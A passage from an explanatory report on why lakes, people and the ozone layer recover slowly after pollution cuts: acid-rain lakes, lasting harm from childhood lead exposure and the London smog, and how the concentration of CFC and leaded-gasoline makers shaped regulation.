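The absence of the shrimp *Mysis* may explain why the trout in Lake 223 have not fully recovered. Milling found that their total weight averaged 463 kilograms in 1977–1978 and 284 in 2011–2016, a fall of 39%. Trout in Lake 224, which was never acidified, declined by 12% over a similar period. Midge larvae replaced the shrimp in Lake 223 but reached only a fifth of its former biomass, which left less food for the fish. Other explanations remain possible because the comparison covers only one acidified lake and one other. Researchers began a better test in 2019 by returning *Mysis* to the lake, and IISD reports signs of a new population in 2021. If the trout now increase, the shrimp's absence probably explains their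 incomplete recovery.

### The lakes around Sudbury

The nickel and copper smelters at Sudbury, Ontario, and more distant sources acidified over 7,000 lakes. Smelter emissions have fallen by nearly 90% since 1970, according to *Sudbury Past Present and Future*.

Sulphate in the lakes fell substantially. By the early 2000s, lakes at Killarney, in the same region, had sulphate levels close to those around Dorset, 200 kilometres from the smelters, which suggests most of the remaining sulphur was arriving from elsewhere. Acidity improved less evenly. Some Killarney lakes had risen above pH 6, but many were still highly acidic. McNicol, Turner and colleagues found that in south-eastern Canada, only lakes near smelters that had cut emissions dramatically recovered nearly as much as expected. Elsewhere sulphate had declined, but pH had improved less.

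Changes in wildlife are harder to interpret because the smelters also released metals. One smelter closed in 1972, and *Biological recovery of two previously acidified, metal-contaminated lakes near Sudbury Ontario, Canada* (1995) describes two small lakes beside it. Baby Lake had a pH of 4.0–4.2 and Alice Lake 5.9–6.3, yet both had almost no algae and neither had any fish or animal plankton. Trout survived at pH 5.1 in Lake 223, so acid alone can't explain the lack of life in Alice Lake. Copper and nickel are the likely reason. Sediments from Baby Lake show that acid-sensitive algae have since recovered, but animals have returned unevenly across the region. *Novel zooplankton community compositions in lakes that have recovered from acidification* reports that some lakes that have recovered chemically now hold different mixtures of plankton than they once did.

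### The Adirondacks

The Adirondack Mountains have one of the longest records of lakes damaged by acid rain from distant pollution sources. The EPA compared trends there with those in other sensitive parts of the eastern United States, mostly for 1990–2022.

| Region | Waters monitored | Share with falling sulphate | Share with rising ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adirondacks | 58 lakes | 98% | 90% |
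| New England | 26 lakes | 100% | 77% |
| Catskills and northern Appalachians | 9 streams | 78% | 67% |
| Central Appalachians | 70 streams | 66% | 19% |

The central Appalachians lag because their soils stored sulphate during decades of heavy pollution and are still releasing it. Sulphate has risen in 4% of the streams there.

Across 43 Adirondack lakes, average acid-neutralizing capacity rose from 3 µeq/L in the mid-1980s to 30 by around 2010. That is above the lower of two thresholds for healthy aquatic life but below the higher one. Acid deposition no longer prevents further improvement in most of the region. In 2000–2002, 57% of the 1,892 Adirondack lakes and streams that EPA modelled received more acid than their critical load, and by 2020–2022 only 5% did. A lake that stays below its critical load should eventually recover, but the calculation does not estimate when.

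The best evidence on fish comes from streams. Baldigo and colleagues compared stream surveys from 1979–1984 with surveys from 2014–2021. Springtime acid-neutralizing capacity (ANC) rose by an average of 38.5 µeq/L, and toxic aluminium fell. The average number of fish species per site more than doubled, and fish density more than tripled. Brook trout spread from 20 sites to 33, but their average density barely changed, so most of the additional fish belonged to other species.

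Trout can return to a lake before its acid-neutralising capacity (ANC) improves, as they did in Honnedaga Lake. By the late 1970s biologists thought the lake had lost its brook trout, but some had survived in the streams that feed it. They had recolonised the lake by 2000, according to *Chemical and biological recovery from acid deposition within the Honnedaga Lake watershed*. Sulphate, nitrate and aluminium had fallen by then, while ANC and calcium had not changed. The drop in aluminium was apparently enough for the trout to return, and the surviving fish were close by.

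The EPA is withdrawing its funding for laboratory analysis in the long-running Adirondack lake programme, according to Adirondack Explorer's *Adirondack Watershed Institute, partners explore support options as EPA cuts funding*. Future records may therefore be less complete.

### Why acidity falls more slowly than sulphate

Soil regains calcium mainly as the rock beneath it weathers, which can take many decades on granite and similar rock. In the 36 Swedish lakes that Futter and colleagues studied, sulphate fell substantially between 1987 and 2012, but base cations fell too, so alkalinity rose only slightly.

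Falling calcium in a lake may mean that the soil has run short of it, though it may only mean that weaker acid is washing less of it out. Norwegian data help to distinguish the two. *Diverging trends in Ca and Mg under chemical recovery* (Vogt, Austnes and colleagues, 2023) reports that calcium rose between 1995 and 2019 in every region of Norway except the south, where acid rain had been heaviest, even though sulphate fell everywhere. *Trends and patterns in surface water chemistry in Europe and North America* (Vogt, Arle and Austnes, 2024), a wider survey covering years up to 2020, describes the overall chemical recovery as strong and also found unexpected increases in calcium at some sites. Lasting calcium depletion therefore seems to be more a problem of the worst-hit places than a general one.

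Natural acids also keep lake pH low. As soils become less acidic, they release more dissolved organic matter, which is weakly acidic and turns lakes brown. In many of the Swedish lakes, organic acids now supply about as much acidity as inorganic ones. Such a lake may be close to its natural state even though its pH is low.

In Massachusetts, sulphate declined between 1983 and 2025 at nearly all the sites that UMass Amherst tracks, but pH rose at only 31% of them, fell at 9% and did not change at 60%. The share of sites classed as acidic rose from 46% to 60% between 2024 and 2025. The university links this increase to heavy spring rain and runoff, so it probably doesn't mean that acid rain has returned.

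Road salt is a newer complication, affecting an estimated 77% of Adirondack surface waters, according to the Adirondack Watershed Institute's *How's my (Lake) Water*. Its sodium can displace calcium from soil much as acid does.

### Why the animals return later still

Honnedaga's trout had a refuge upstream. A lake without one may stay fishless, as Brooktrout Lake did until biologists stocked it. Czech sulphur emissions have fallen to their 1870s level, but the Czech mountain lakes Plešné and Černé still have no fish, according to *Aquatic quillworts, Isoëtes echinospora and I. lacustris under acidic stress*.

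Short bursts of acid can also undo a recovery that looks complete from average measurements. Melting snow or a storm may send acid water into a lake for a few days, which can kill that year's young if eggs are hatching at the time. Routine sampling can easily miss these bursts.

A recovering lake may not regain the same mix of species it had before acidification. *Recovery of acidified surface waters in response to reduced atmospheric pollution* (Jones, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 British lakes and streams from 1988 to 2025. Acid-sensitive species were returning at the sites with the clearest chemical recovery, which is good evidence that the emission cuts worked. But new species mostly replaced existing ones, without much increase in the total number of species. Jones and colleagues also see signs that warming and extra nitrogen are moving some sites away from their earlier condition.

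Low calcium can favour different plankton even after the acid has gone. *Daphnia*, the water fleas that many small fish eat, need a lot of calcium for their shells. *Holopedium*, a relative that lives inside a ball of jelly, needs much less, and it has replaced *Daphnia* in some low-calcium Canadian lakes. The jelly protects it from small predators, so less food may reach the fish. Low calcium isn't the only possible cause of an increase in *Holopedium*. In Lake 223, both *Holopedium* and large *Daphnia* became more abundant after *Mysis* disappeared.

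### What liming can do

Liming means spreading crushed limestone on a lake or the land around it. It neutralises acid, adds calcium and makes aluminium less soluble, so it can keep fish alive while emissions are still falling.

The effect of liming a lake wears off as new water flows in. If a lake replaces its water every two years on average and its streams are still acid, then by the one-box equation e^(−5/2), or about 8%, of the added neutralising capacity remains after five years. Liming the surrounding land lasts longer because it restores some of the soil's calcium, but it takes more limestone and can harm mosses and other plants suited to acid ground.

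Near Sudbury, the animal plankton in moderately damaged Nelson Lake recovered completely within a decade of liming. In Hannah and Middle lakes, where acid and metals had wiped out many local populations, the plankton had not recovered after three decades. Liming made the water there much more habitable but could not bring back the missing species.

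## Which harms stayed with the people exposed?

Lead can injure a young child's brain, and the damage can last for decades after the lead has left the blood. Babies who breathed the London smog of 1952 were probably more likely to have asthma later in childhood. Skin cancer may appear half a century after the sun exposure that started it.

### Where lead goes in the body

Lead ions have the same charge as calcium ions, and the body treats the two metals in much the same way. The kidneys excrete some of the lead in the blood, and the skeleton builds some of it into bone in place of calcium. So although blood lead halves in about a month once exposure stops, lead in dense bone takes decades to halve.

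Lead stored in bone returns to the blood slowly as the body breaks down and rebuilds its skeleton, and faster in pregnancy and old age. In 2017–2018, the 5% of American adults with the most lead in their blood had more than 2.62 µg/dL, compared with 1.09 for the top 5% of people aged 12 to 19, according to USAFacts' *Who's affected by elevated lead levels in the US?* The younger group was born after the 1996 ban on leaded road fuel. Lead stored in adults' bones probably explains part of the difference, although some adults also encounter lead at work.

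Nerve cells need calcium to grow and to pass signals, and lead interferes with both. *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) cites evidence that lead slows nerve conduction, damages the insulation around nerve fibres and reduces the volume of brain tissue. Lead does the most harm in the womb and early infancy, while the brain is forming. Circuits that formed badly at that age do not necessarily re-form when the lead leaves the body, so an adult who was injured by lead as a toddler can still have the damage even if a blood test is normal.

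### Four decades in Dunedin

*Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status* (Reuben, Caspi and colleagues, 2017) draws on a study that has followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–1973. Researchers tested the children's IQ at ages 7 and 9 and took blood from many of them at 11. Of the 1,007 participants still alive at 38, 565 had a childhood lead reading. Their blood lead averaged 11 µg/dL, mostly from car exhaust, and 94% had more than 5 µg/dL.

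Each additional 5 µg/dL of blood lead at age 11 was associated with an IQ 1.61 points lower at age 38 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.48), after adjustment for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and the family's social position. Relative to the whole cohort, participants who had been above 10 µg/dL lost an average of 1.7 IQ points between childhood and age 38, while the others gained 1.2. A doctor would not notice a change this small in one patient, but the more exposed children also ended up in slightly lower-status jobs relative to their parents, and the decline in IQ statistically accounted for 40% of that association.

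In many cities, poor children take in more lead, which makes its effects hard to separate from those of poverty. In Dunedin, rich and poor children had similar lead levels, which removes poverty as the most obvious alternative explanation. But the study is observational and cannot establish that lead caused the decline.

Blood lead at 11 had almost no correlation with IQ at 7 and 9 (−0.03), but a small and statistically significant one with IQ at 38 (−0.11). If lead had done all its harm in infancy, the correlation should have appeared by age 7. The harm may have emerged slowly, or lead absorbed later in childhood may have caused much of it. Reuben and colleagues could not tell which, because they had only one blood measurement per person.

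New Zealand began to remove lead from gasoline in the late 1980s and finished in 1996, when the participants were in their early twenties. The difference in IQ was still there about 15 years later, and it may last much longer. In *Childhood Lead Exposure and Cognitive Functioning Among Older Adults*, Lee, Lee and Warren (2021) estimated the childhood exposure of Americans born between 1924 and 1940 from the water chemistry and pipes of the cities where they lived in 1940. Those with higher estimated exposure did worse on cognitive tests between 1998 and 2016. This evidence is weaker than Dunedin's because nobody measured the lead in these people's blood when they were children.

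### The succimer trial

Succimer is a chelating drug, meaning it binds to lead so that the body can excrete it. Rogan, Dietrich and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children*, tested whether it would also protect children's minds. They enrolled 780 children aged 12 to 33 months, most of them poor, with blood lead between 20 and 44 µg/dL. They randomly assigned 396 to succimer and 384 to a placebo, for up to three 26-day courses. Workers cleaned nearly all the homes in both groups to reduce lead dust, so the main difference between the groups was the drug.

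| | Succimer | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood lead at the start, µg/dL | 26 | 26 |
| Blood lead after seven weeks, as a share of the starting level | 72% | 88% |
| Average IQ after three years | 80.6 | 80.6 |

One week into treatment, blood lead was 11 µg/dL lower in the succimer group than in the placebo group. It then rebounded, presumably because lead stored in bone was returning to the blood. Each further course lowered it again, but only temporarily. A year after treatment began, the two groups had almost the same blood lead. After adjustment for small differences at the start, the treated children's IQ was 1.1 points lower than the placebo group's (confidence interval 2.6 lower to 0.5 higher). *The Effect of Chelation on Blood Pressure in Lead-Exposed Children*, a later study of the same children, still found no benefit at about age seven.

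The succimer trial is the strongest evidence here that removing a pollutant need not undo its harm, because children were randomly assigned to receive the drug or not. Earlier studies without random assignment had more hopeful results. In one, the children whose blood lead fell most also gained the most IQ points. But parents who reduced their child's exposure may also have helped the child's development in other ways. Random assignment spreads such parents evenly between the groups.

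The trial's main weakness is that the drug did not lower blood lead by very much. Over the first six months, the treated children averaged only 4.5 µg/dL less than the others. Observational studies link a rise from 10 to 20 µg/dL with a loss of 2 to 3 IQ points. If lowering blood lead reversed the loss at the same rate, the expected gain would be

4.5 × (2 to 3) / 10 ≈ 0.9 to 1.4 points

The trial's confidence interval extends only to a gain of 0.5, so even this modest recovery looks unlikely. A smaller one remains possible, since the difference in blood lead was brief and each extra microgram seems to do less harm at high levels than at low ones. The trial also could not test what would happen if a drug removed the lead from children's bones. But one of the best drugs available did not produce a substantial recovery in the trial's children, who had moderately high blood lead.

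Animal studies suggest that more repair may be possible. *Succimer Chelation Improves Learning, Attention, and Arousal Regulation in Lead-Exposed Rats* (Stangle, Smith and colleagues, 2006) found that succimer helped rats exposed to lead but caused lasting cognitive impairment in rats that had not been exposed. This is a good reason not to give it to children with little lead in their blood. Chelation is still valuable in severe poisoning. *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese* credits earlier chelating drugs with dramatically reducing deaths among children with symptoms of lead poisoning.

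### How many living Americans were exposed

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) reports that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015, or 53.5% of the population, had blood lead above 5 µg/dL as young children. About 54 million had been above 15 µg/dL. The researchers estimated that the population had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each.

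For this count, McFarland and colleagues used blood tests from 11,616 children in the national survey for 1976 to 2016. They had no tests for 1940 to 1975, so they estimated blood lead from the amount of leaded gasoline Americans used each year. This assumes that gasoline use and blood lead were related in the same way before 1976 as between 1976 and 1993. That could be wrong if, for example, lead had built up in city soil by the 1970s and was adding to children's exposure. The method may also miss very high exposures from old paint and pipes, and it treats immigrants as though they had grown up in the United States.

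The IQ estimate needs two further assumptions. It applies results from children aged 5 to 10 in several countries, which were observational, and it supposes that the loss lasts for life. Dunedin supports the second assumption, at least up to age 38. As a rough check on the size of the loss, Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, reviewed observational studies of lead and learning and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to reach print more often than dull ones. They estimate a loss of 0.12 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of blood lead. The gap between a child at 15 µg/dL and one at 1 is then

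0.12 × ln(15) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

That would be about 5 points on an IQ scale, close to the estimate of 5.9 points for people born around 1970. Learning tests are not IQ tests, but the similar results suggest that the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

### Lead and crime

Studies link childhood lead to aggression, impulsiveness and worse results at school, so it is plausible that removing lead reduced violent crime. Some researchers have credited it with as much as 90% of the fall. Higney and colleagues pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found signs of publication bias. After correcting for it, the average partial correlation between lead and crime was 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is usually considered small. Among studies that used natural experiments or similar methods to isolate the effect of lead, it was 0.01.

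*Life Unleaded* (Higney, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of this analysis, estimates that the drop in lead may account for 7–28% of the fall in American homicide. Lead probably contributed to crime, but most of the fall in homicide must have other causes.

### Smog, sunlight and later disease

The Great Smog lasted five days, so researchers can compare people born only months apart. *Early-Life Exposure to the Great Smog of 1952* (Bharadwaj, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2016) uses a survey of 2,916 people born between 1945 and 1955. It compares childhood asthma among Londoners who were babies during the smog with childhood asthma among Londoners born earlier or conceived later. It then subtracts the corresponding difference among people born outside London. This removes the effects of London's permanent features and of anything that affected babies throughout England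 that year.

Exposure in the first year of life raised the risk of childhood asthma by 19.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.4 to 36.4). Only 4% of the whole sample reported childhood asthma. The estimated 9.5-point increase in adult asthma was not statistically significant.

Von Hinke and Sørensen (2022) point out in *The Long-Term Effects of Early-Life Pollution Exposure* that the sample included just 15 exposed infants. An increase of 20 percentage points among 15 people is three extra cases, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain. Von Hinke and Sørensen made a similar comparison using the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. At around age 60, those exposed in the womb or in early childhood had more respiratory disease and lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but did not have more heart disease or cancer. The effects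 were generally larger for people whose mothers had breathed the smog in the first six months of pregnancy. These results from a much larger sample make it more likely that the smog did lasting harm, even if the asthma estimate is too high.

Skin cancer takes longer to appear. Ultraviolet light can bond neighbouring parts of a DNA strand together. Skin cells repair most of this damage, but a faulty repair leaves a mutation that every descendant of the cell inherits. A cancer usually needs several mutations, which can take decades to accumulate. Someone who was 10 in 2000, when the ozone layer was close to its thinnest, will be 60 in 2050 and could then develop a cancer that began with a childhood sunburn. Ozone loss can therefore keep causing new cancers long after the layer starts to thicken. Reducing ultraviolet light still helps people who already carry mutations, because it makes further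 ones less likely. Doctors cannot tell which tumours are due to ozone loss, because ordinary sunlight causes the same kind of damage.

### How the average recovers without anyone healing

The 96% fall in young children's blood lead comes from surveys of children who were under six at the time. It does not cover the children of 1970, who are now in their fifties. An average across all ages would include them, but that average can also improve without any change in their injuries.

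Let s be the share of the population born in a given period, and d the average damage among those people. The average damage across the population is D = Σ s d, and over a short time it changes by

ΔD = Σ d Δs + Σ s Δd

The first sum measures generational replacement, in which badly harmed age groups shrink as a share of the population and less harmed ones grow. The second measures change within people, including any healing. Blood lead can fall quickly through change within people. In the late 1970s, it fell far too fast for births and deaths to explain.

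McFarland and colleagues assume that people never regain the IQ points they lost to lead in childhood. The average loss still falls from 2.6 points in 2015 to a projected 2.0 in 2030, because the loss differs widely between generations and the mix of generations in the population changes.

| Born | Share above 5 µg/dL in early childhood | Age at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | 63% | 80–84 |
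| 1956–1960 | 94% | 70–74 |
| 1966–1970 | 100% | 60–64 |
| 1976–1980 | 99% | 50–54 |
| 1986–1990 | 37% | 40–44 |
| 1996–2000 | 13% | 30–34 |
| 2011–2015 | 1% | 15–19 |

In this projection, the number of Americans who had high childhood lead exposure falls by about 21 million between 2015 and 2030 as people die. The population grows by 31 million over the same period, which lowers the average further. Even so, 43% of Americans in 2030 will have had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as young children.

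Younger Americans will take most of this century to replace the generations heavily exposed to leaded gasoline. The youngest of those generations, born in 1976–1980, will be 86 to 90 in 2066, when ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level. By this estimate, the cognitive loss from leaded gasoline will last about as long in the American population as the damage to Antarctic ozone, even though lead leaves the blood within months and CFCs stay in the air for decades.

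## Did it help that few firms made the pollutants?

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and nearly all its tetraethyllead. This concentration helped governments end CFC production quickly once the largest producer stood to gain from the change. But it also let the lead industry influence the evidence for decades, and it gave the last major maker of tetraethyllead a strong reason to keep selling it.

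### One inventor, two products

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), had a leading part in inventing both leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). GM's researchers first tried lead as a cure for engine knock in 1921. They knew of other additives that worked but thought they could make more money from lead, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could capture 20% of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, and DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it. That October Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyllead in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had already suffered from lead poisoning.

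In 1928 Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary invented CFCs, according to a Duke University timeline. Refrigerators of the time used gases that could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs did neither. Midgley died in 1944, thirty years before Rowland and Molina linked CFCs to ozone loss.

### Who made them

In 1985 DuPont had 50% of the American CFC market and 27% of the world's (Smith, 1998). The other large producers at the treaty talks were ICI, Allied Signal, Atochem and Montefluos. CFCs are fairly simple to make, so small plants existed in many places. In 1986, 22 countries had CFC plants, nine of them developing countries, according to *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015). But the larger plants in developed countries made about 95% of the total.

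Even fewer companies made tetraethyllead. Only four made it in the United States in 1974, when DuPont had 38.4% of the American market, Ethyl 33.5%, PPG 16.2% and Nalco 11.8%. Companies then stopped making it as limits on leaded gasoline shrank the market. Ethyl agreed to stop in 1993–94 under a deal with Octel, a British company, according to a complaint by the FTC, the US competition regulator. By 1999 only Octel and two other firms in the world still made lead additives, and Octel was buying one of them, according to the FTC's *Prohibited trade practices*. Octel renamed itself Innospec in 2006 and became the last major maker.

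The FTC attached conditions to that purchase to keep prices competitive for buyers of lead additives, who by then used them in aviation and racing fuel. This was ordinary competition policy, but it worked against pollution control, because higher prices from a single maker would have encouraged buyers to switch.

### Why the treaty limited production

Less than 2% of CFCs and halons escaped during manufacture, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report from a US government laboratory. Most escaped later, as people used, tested and threw away equipment. But governments could not monitor every owner of a refrigerator or spray can, so the Montreal Protocol limited production, consumption and trade. In the United States, that meant dealing with seven companies.

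The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by closing a factory and importing the same amount. Its limits apply to a weighted total,

L = Σ w m

where m is the tonnes of each substance and w is its ozone depletion potential, the damage a tonne does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country could therefore make 1.25 tonnes of it for every tonne of CFC-11 it gave up, and companies could start with whichever cuts cost least. Halons had a separate limit because some of them do up to ten times as much damage per tonne.

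The 1987 Montreal Protocol froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then required a 20% cut by 1993 and a 50% cut by 1998. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed that the main industrial countries would stop making CFCs by January 1996.

Trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also planned to ban imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and to consider banning goods made using CFCs, which could have included televisions and computers. A country that stayed out risked losing its supply of CFCs and its export markets, and the risk grew with every new member. This threat was credible partly because the countries with the largest producers had signed.

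Developing countries were harder to win over. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. China and India had not joined by 1989. They had about 1.9 billion people between them, so at the full allowance they could have used

1.9 billion × 0.3 kg ≈ 570,000 tonnes a year

That is about 70% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies in the industry's survey produced worldwide in 1987. Having production concentrated in a few rich countries therefore helped only if governments acted before it spread.

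In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It compensated owners of CFC factories for lost profits and for closing their plants early. Seidel and colleagues report that the fund approved $275 million to end production in five countries by 2010, including $150 million for China and $82 million for India. Such a buyout is practical when there are few factories, because officials can visit each one and agree on a price.

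### What large producers could do

Large companies could also develop replacements faster than small ones. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how thirteen CFC producers pooled their safety and environmental testing of substitutes soon after the treaty. They still competed on production and sales. In 1988, experts estimated that new compounds would take at least five years to reach the market, but ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial plants for one of the main substitutes in 1990.

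Patents also made the treaty more attractive to large producers and the transition harder for others. The large producers' CFC patents had expired decades earlier, but a few multinationals initially controlled the processes for making the replacements. When several Indian producers looked into licensing one, the owners offered a very high fee, a minority stake in a joint venture, or a licence that restricted exports. The Indian companies accepted none of these. China avoided the problem in one case by spending $17 million of its compensation on a plant that used a Chinese company's own patents.

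### Why did DuPont change its position?

DuPont promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against further American controls. Its position then changed in stages.

| Date | DuPont's position | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | Industry spokesman tells the Senate that more regulation is unjustified, while DuPont scientists begin a review | Researchers know of the ozone hole but dispute its cause |
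| September 1986 | Supports an international limit | DuPont's modelling predicts significant ozone loss if production keeps growing |
| September 1987 | Supports the treaty's 50% cut | Flights over Antarctica are still gathering data |
| Early 1988 | Rejects a request from senators to stop production | The flights have linked chlorine to the hole |
| 24 March 1988 | Announces a complete phase-out | Nine days earlier, an international panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too |

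DuPont said it changed its position because of the science. This account fits the final step well. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the only industry member of the panel, and senior managers accepted his and a colleague's recommendation within a week of the panel's report. But the science explains DuPont's 1986 change less well, because that change came a year before the Antarctic flights. The company's review also used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 WMO report, so it relied mostly on work that was already public.

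*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on profit. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and they were hard enough to make that few companies could compete. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

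DuPont's research spending is consistent with this. The company spent nothing on substitutes in the early 1980s, about $5 million after the discovery of the ozone hole, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Smith notes that research spending did not reach the company's usual share of sales until the treaty had secured the market. The size of DuPont's head start is less clear. Falkner reports that it spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, but Smith's figure is only $3–4 million a year.

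Profit cannot be the whole explanation either. In 1980 DuPont was already earning little from CFCs and had identified possible substitutes, yet it opposed regulation. By 1986 the ozone hole had made strict American rules seem likely, and DuPont had reason to prefer a treaty, which would also bind its European rivals, to rules that applied only at home. After the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, European companies had kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the global market.

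Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since DuPont had publicly promised to stop making CFCs if evidence showed they were harmful. But it was probably a weaker motive than regulation, because nobody could trace a particular skin cancer to ozone loss, let alone to one company's CFCs.

DuPont probably acted on a combination of these motives. The prospect of regulation made it willing to accept limits in 1986, the market for substitutes made those limits attractive, and the findings of 1988 led it to bring the end date forward. CFCs were also only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company could afford to lose them. After the announcement, it kept making CFCs until at least 1995, which it said was partly because the US government had asked it to supply them for existing equipment.

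The profits were smaller than the company had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. By 2015 the substitute HFC-134a cost slightly more than twice as much as CFCs had in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation. Producers and officials had forecast that it would cost 3 to 8 times as much.

### How the same companies delayed action

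DuPont's size had also helped it resist regulation. In 1975 a spokesman said industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. CFC makers paid for research into ozone depletion, some of it valuable, and scientists later used the industry's production figures to study emissions. But the companies also argued that governments should wait for the results of the research.

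Thirteen years passed between Rowland and Molina's paper and the treaty. Annual production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the companies that reported it fell from 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, then climbed back to 806,000 in 1987. That adds up to roughly 9 million tonnes over the period, at an average of about 700,000 a year. Industry lobbying was one cause of the delay. Another was that the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss in the early 1980s, from well over 10% to 2–4%, which weakened the case for acting quickly.

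The lead industry delayed action for much longer. Robert Kehoe was Ethyl's chief medical adviser and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, GM and DuPont. At a government conference in 1925, after the refinery deaths, he argued that companies should abandon leaded gasoline if someone proved it dangerous, but not because of opinions about what might happen. This left critics to prove harm while the industry funded most of the relevant research. Kehoe remained the leading American authority on lead for about forty years.

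His argument relied on two kinds of evidence. He found lead in people who lived far from traffic, including Mexican farmers, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also gave volunteers measured doses of lead and found that they eventually excreted about as much as they took in. He saw no poisoning below a blood lead level of about 80 µg/dL, more than five times the average for young American children in the late 1970s.

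Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this in 1965. He had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, which required an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. The Mexican farmers, for example, were a poor comparison group because they ate from dishes with lead glaze. Patterson estimated the natural level in the human body from the chemistry of rocks and seawater, and concluded that Americans carried about 100 times that much. He and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's ice had risen steeply with industry, especially after 1940.

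Kehoe's experiments on excretion had a separate weakness. In the one-box model, intake and removal balance whenever the stock reaches Eτ, however large that is. A balance shows that the amount in the body has stopped rising, but not that the amount is safe.

Patterson's evidence was slow to gain acceptance. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on airborne lead, although he was a leading expert on the subject. The industry's concentration made this kind of influence easier, because a few companies with a shared interest could fund a single laboratory for decades. Thousands of small producers would have struggled to organise anything similar.

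Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyllead, bribed officials to keep their countries buying it. In March 2010 the company and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribery in Iraq and Indonesia. In Iraq, the payments were also meant to make a rival additive fail a test. DuPont could sell replacements to its CFC customers, but refiners who gave up lead could raise octane by changing their refining process, without buying a replacement. Innospec therefore had much less to gain than DuPont from a phase-out, and as other countries stopped using leaded gasoline, each remaining one was worth more to the company.

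### Was concentration necessary?

Sulphur dioxide emissions fell steeply even though they came from thousands of power plants, smelters and factories. The EU and American power companies each cut theirs by about 95% after 1990. Those cuts took around three decades, whereas the main industrial countries ended most CFC production within about eight years of signing the Montreal Protocol. Having fewer producers probably helped, but so did having substitutes that worked in similar equipment, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

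It also helped that officials could find the large sources of sulphur and measure what came out of their chimneys. London's coal fires were much harder to control because they were in so many homes. American lead policy also worked without relying on the small number of additive makers, because EPA set its limits for the country's refiners, which numbered about 150.

CFC production did not stay concentrated either. It moved towards developing countries while they were still allowed to expand it. Because CFCs are simple to make, some factories were later able to produce CFC-11 illegally.

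## Did the substitutes end the harm?

The substitutes for CFCs and leaded gasoline greatly reduced the harms that prompted them, but most caused smaller problems of their own. The first CFC substitutes still deplete ozone, the next ones warm the climate, and some of the newest leave a persistent acid in water. Refiners replaced lead with ingredients that exposed people to benzene and contaminated wells.

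### Four kinds of refrigerant

Chemists shortened the life of each new gas by changing its molecule. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, so hydroxyl destroys most of them before they reach the stratosphere, although some chlorine still gets there. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) have a carbon-carbon double bond that hydroxyl attacks so readily that some HFOs last only days.

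The table gives one gas of each kind. Global warming potential is the warming that a tonne of the gas causes over 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The last column gives M = Eτ for constant emissions of 100 tonnes a year.

| Gas | Residence time | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential | Eventual stock, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 1 | about 10,900 | 10,200 |
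| HCFC-22 | about 12 years | 0.055 | 1,910 | 1,200 |
| HFC-134a | about 14 years | 0 | 1,430 | 1,400 |
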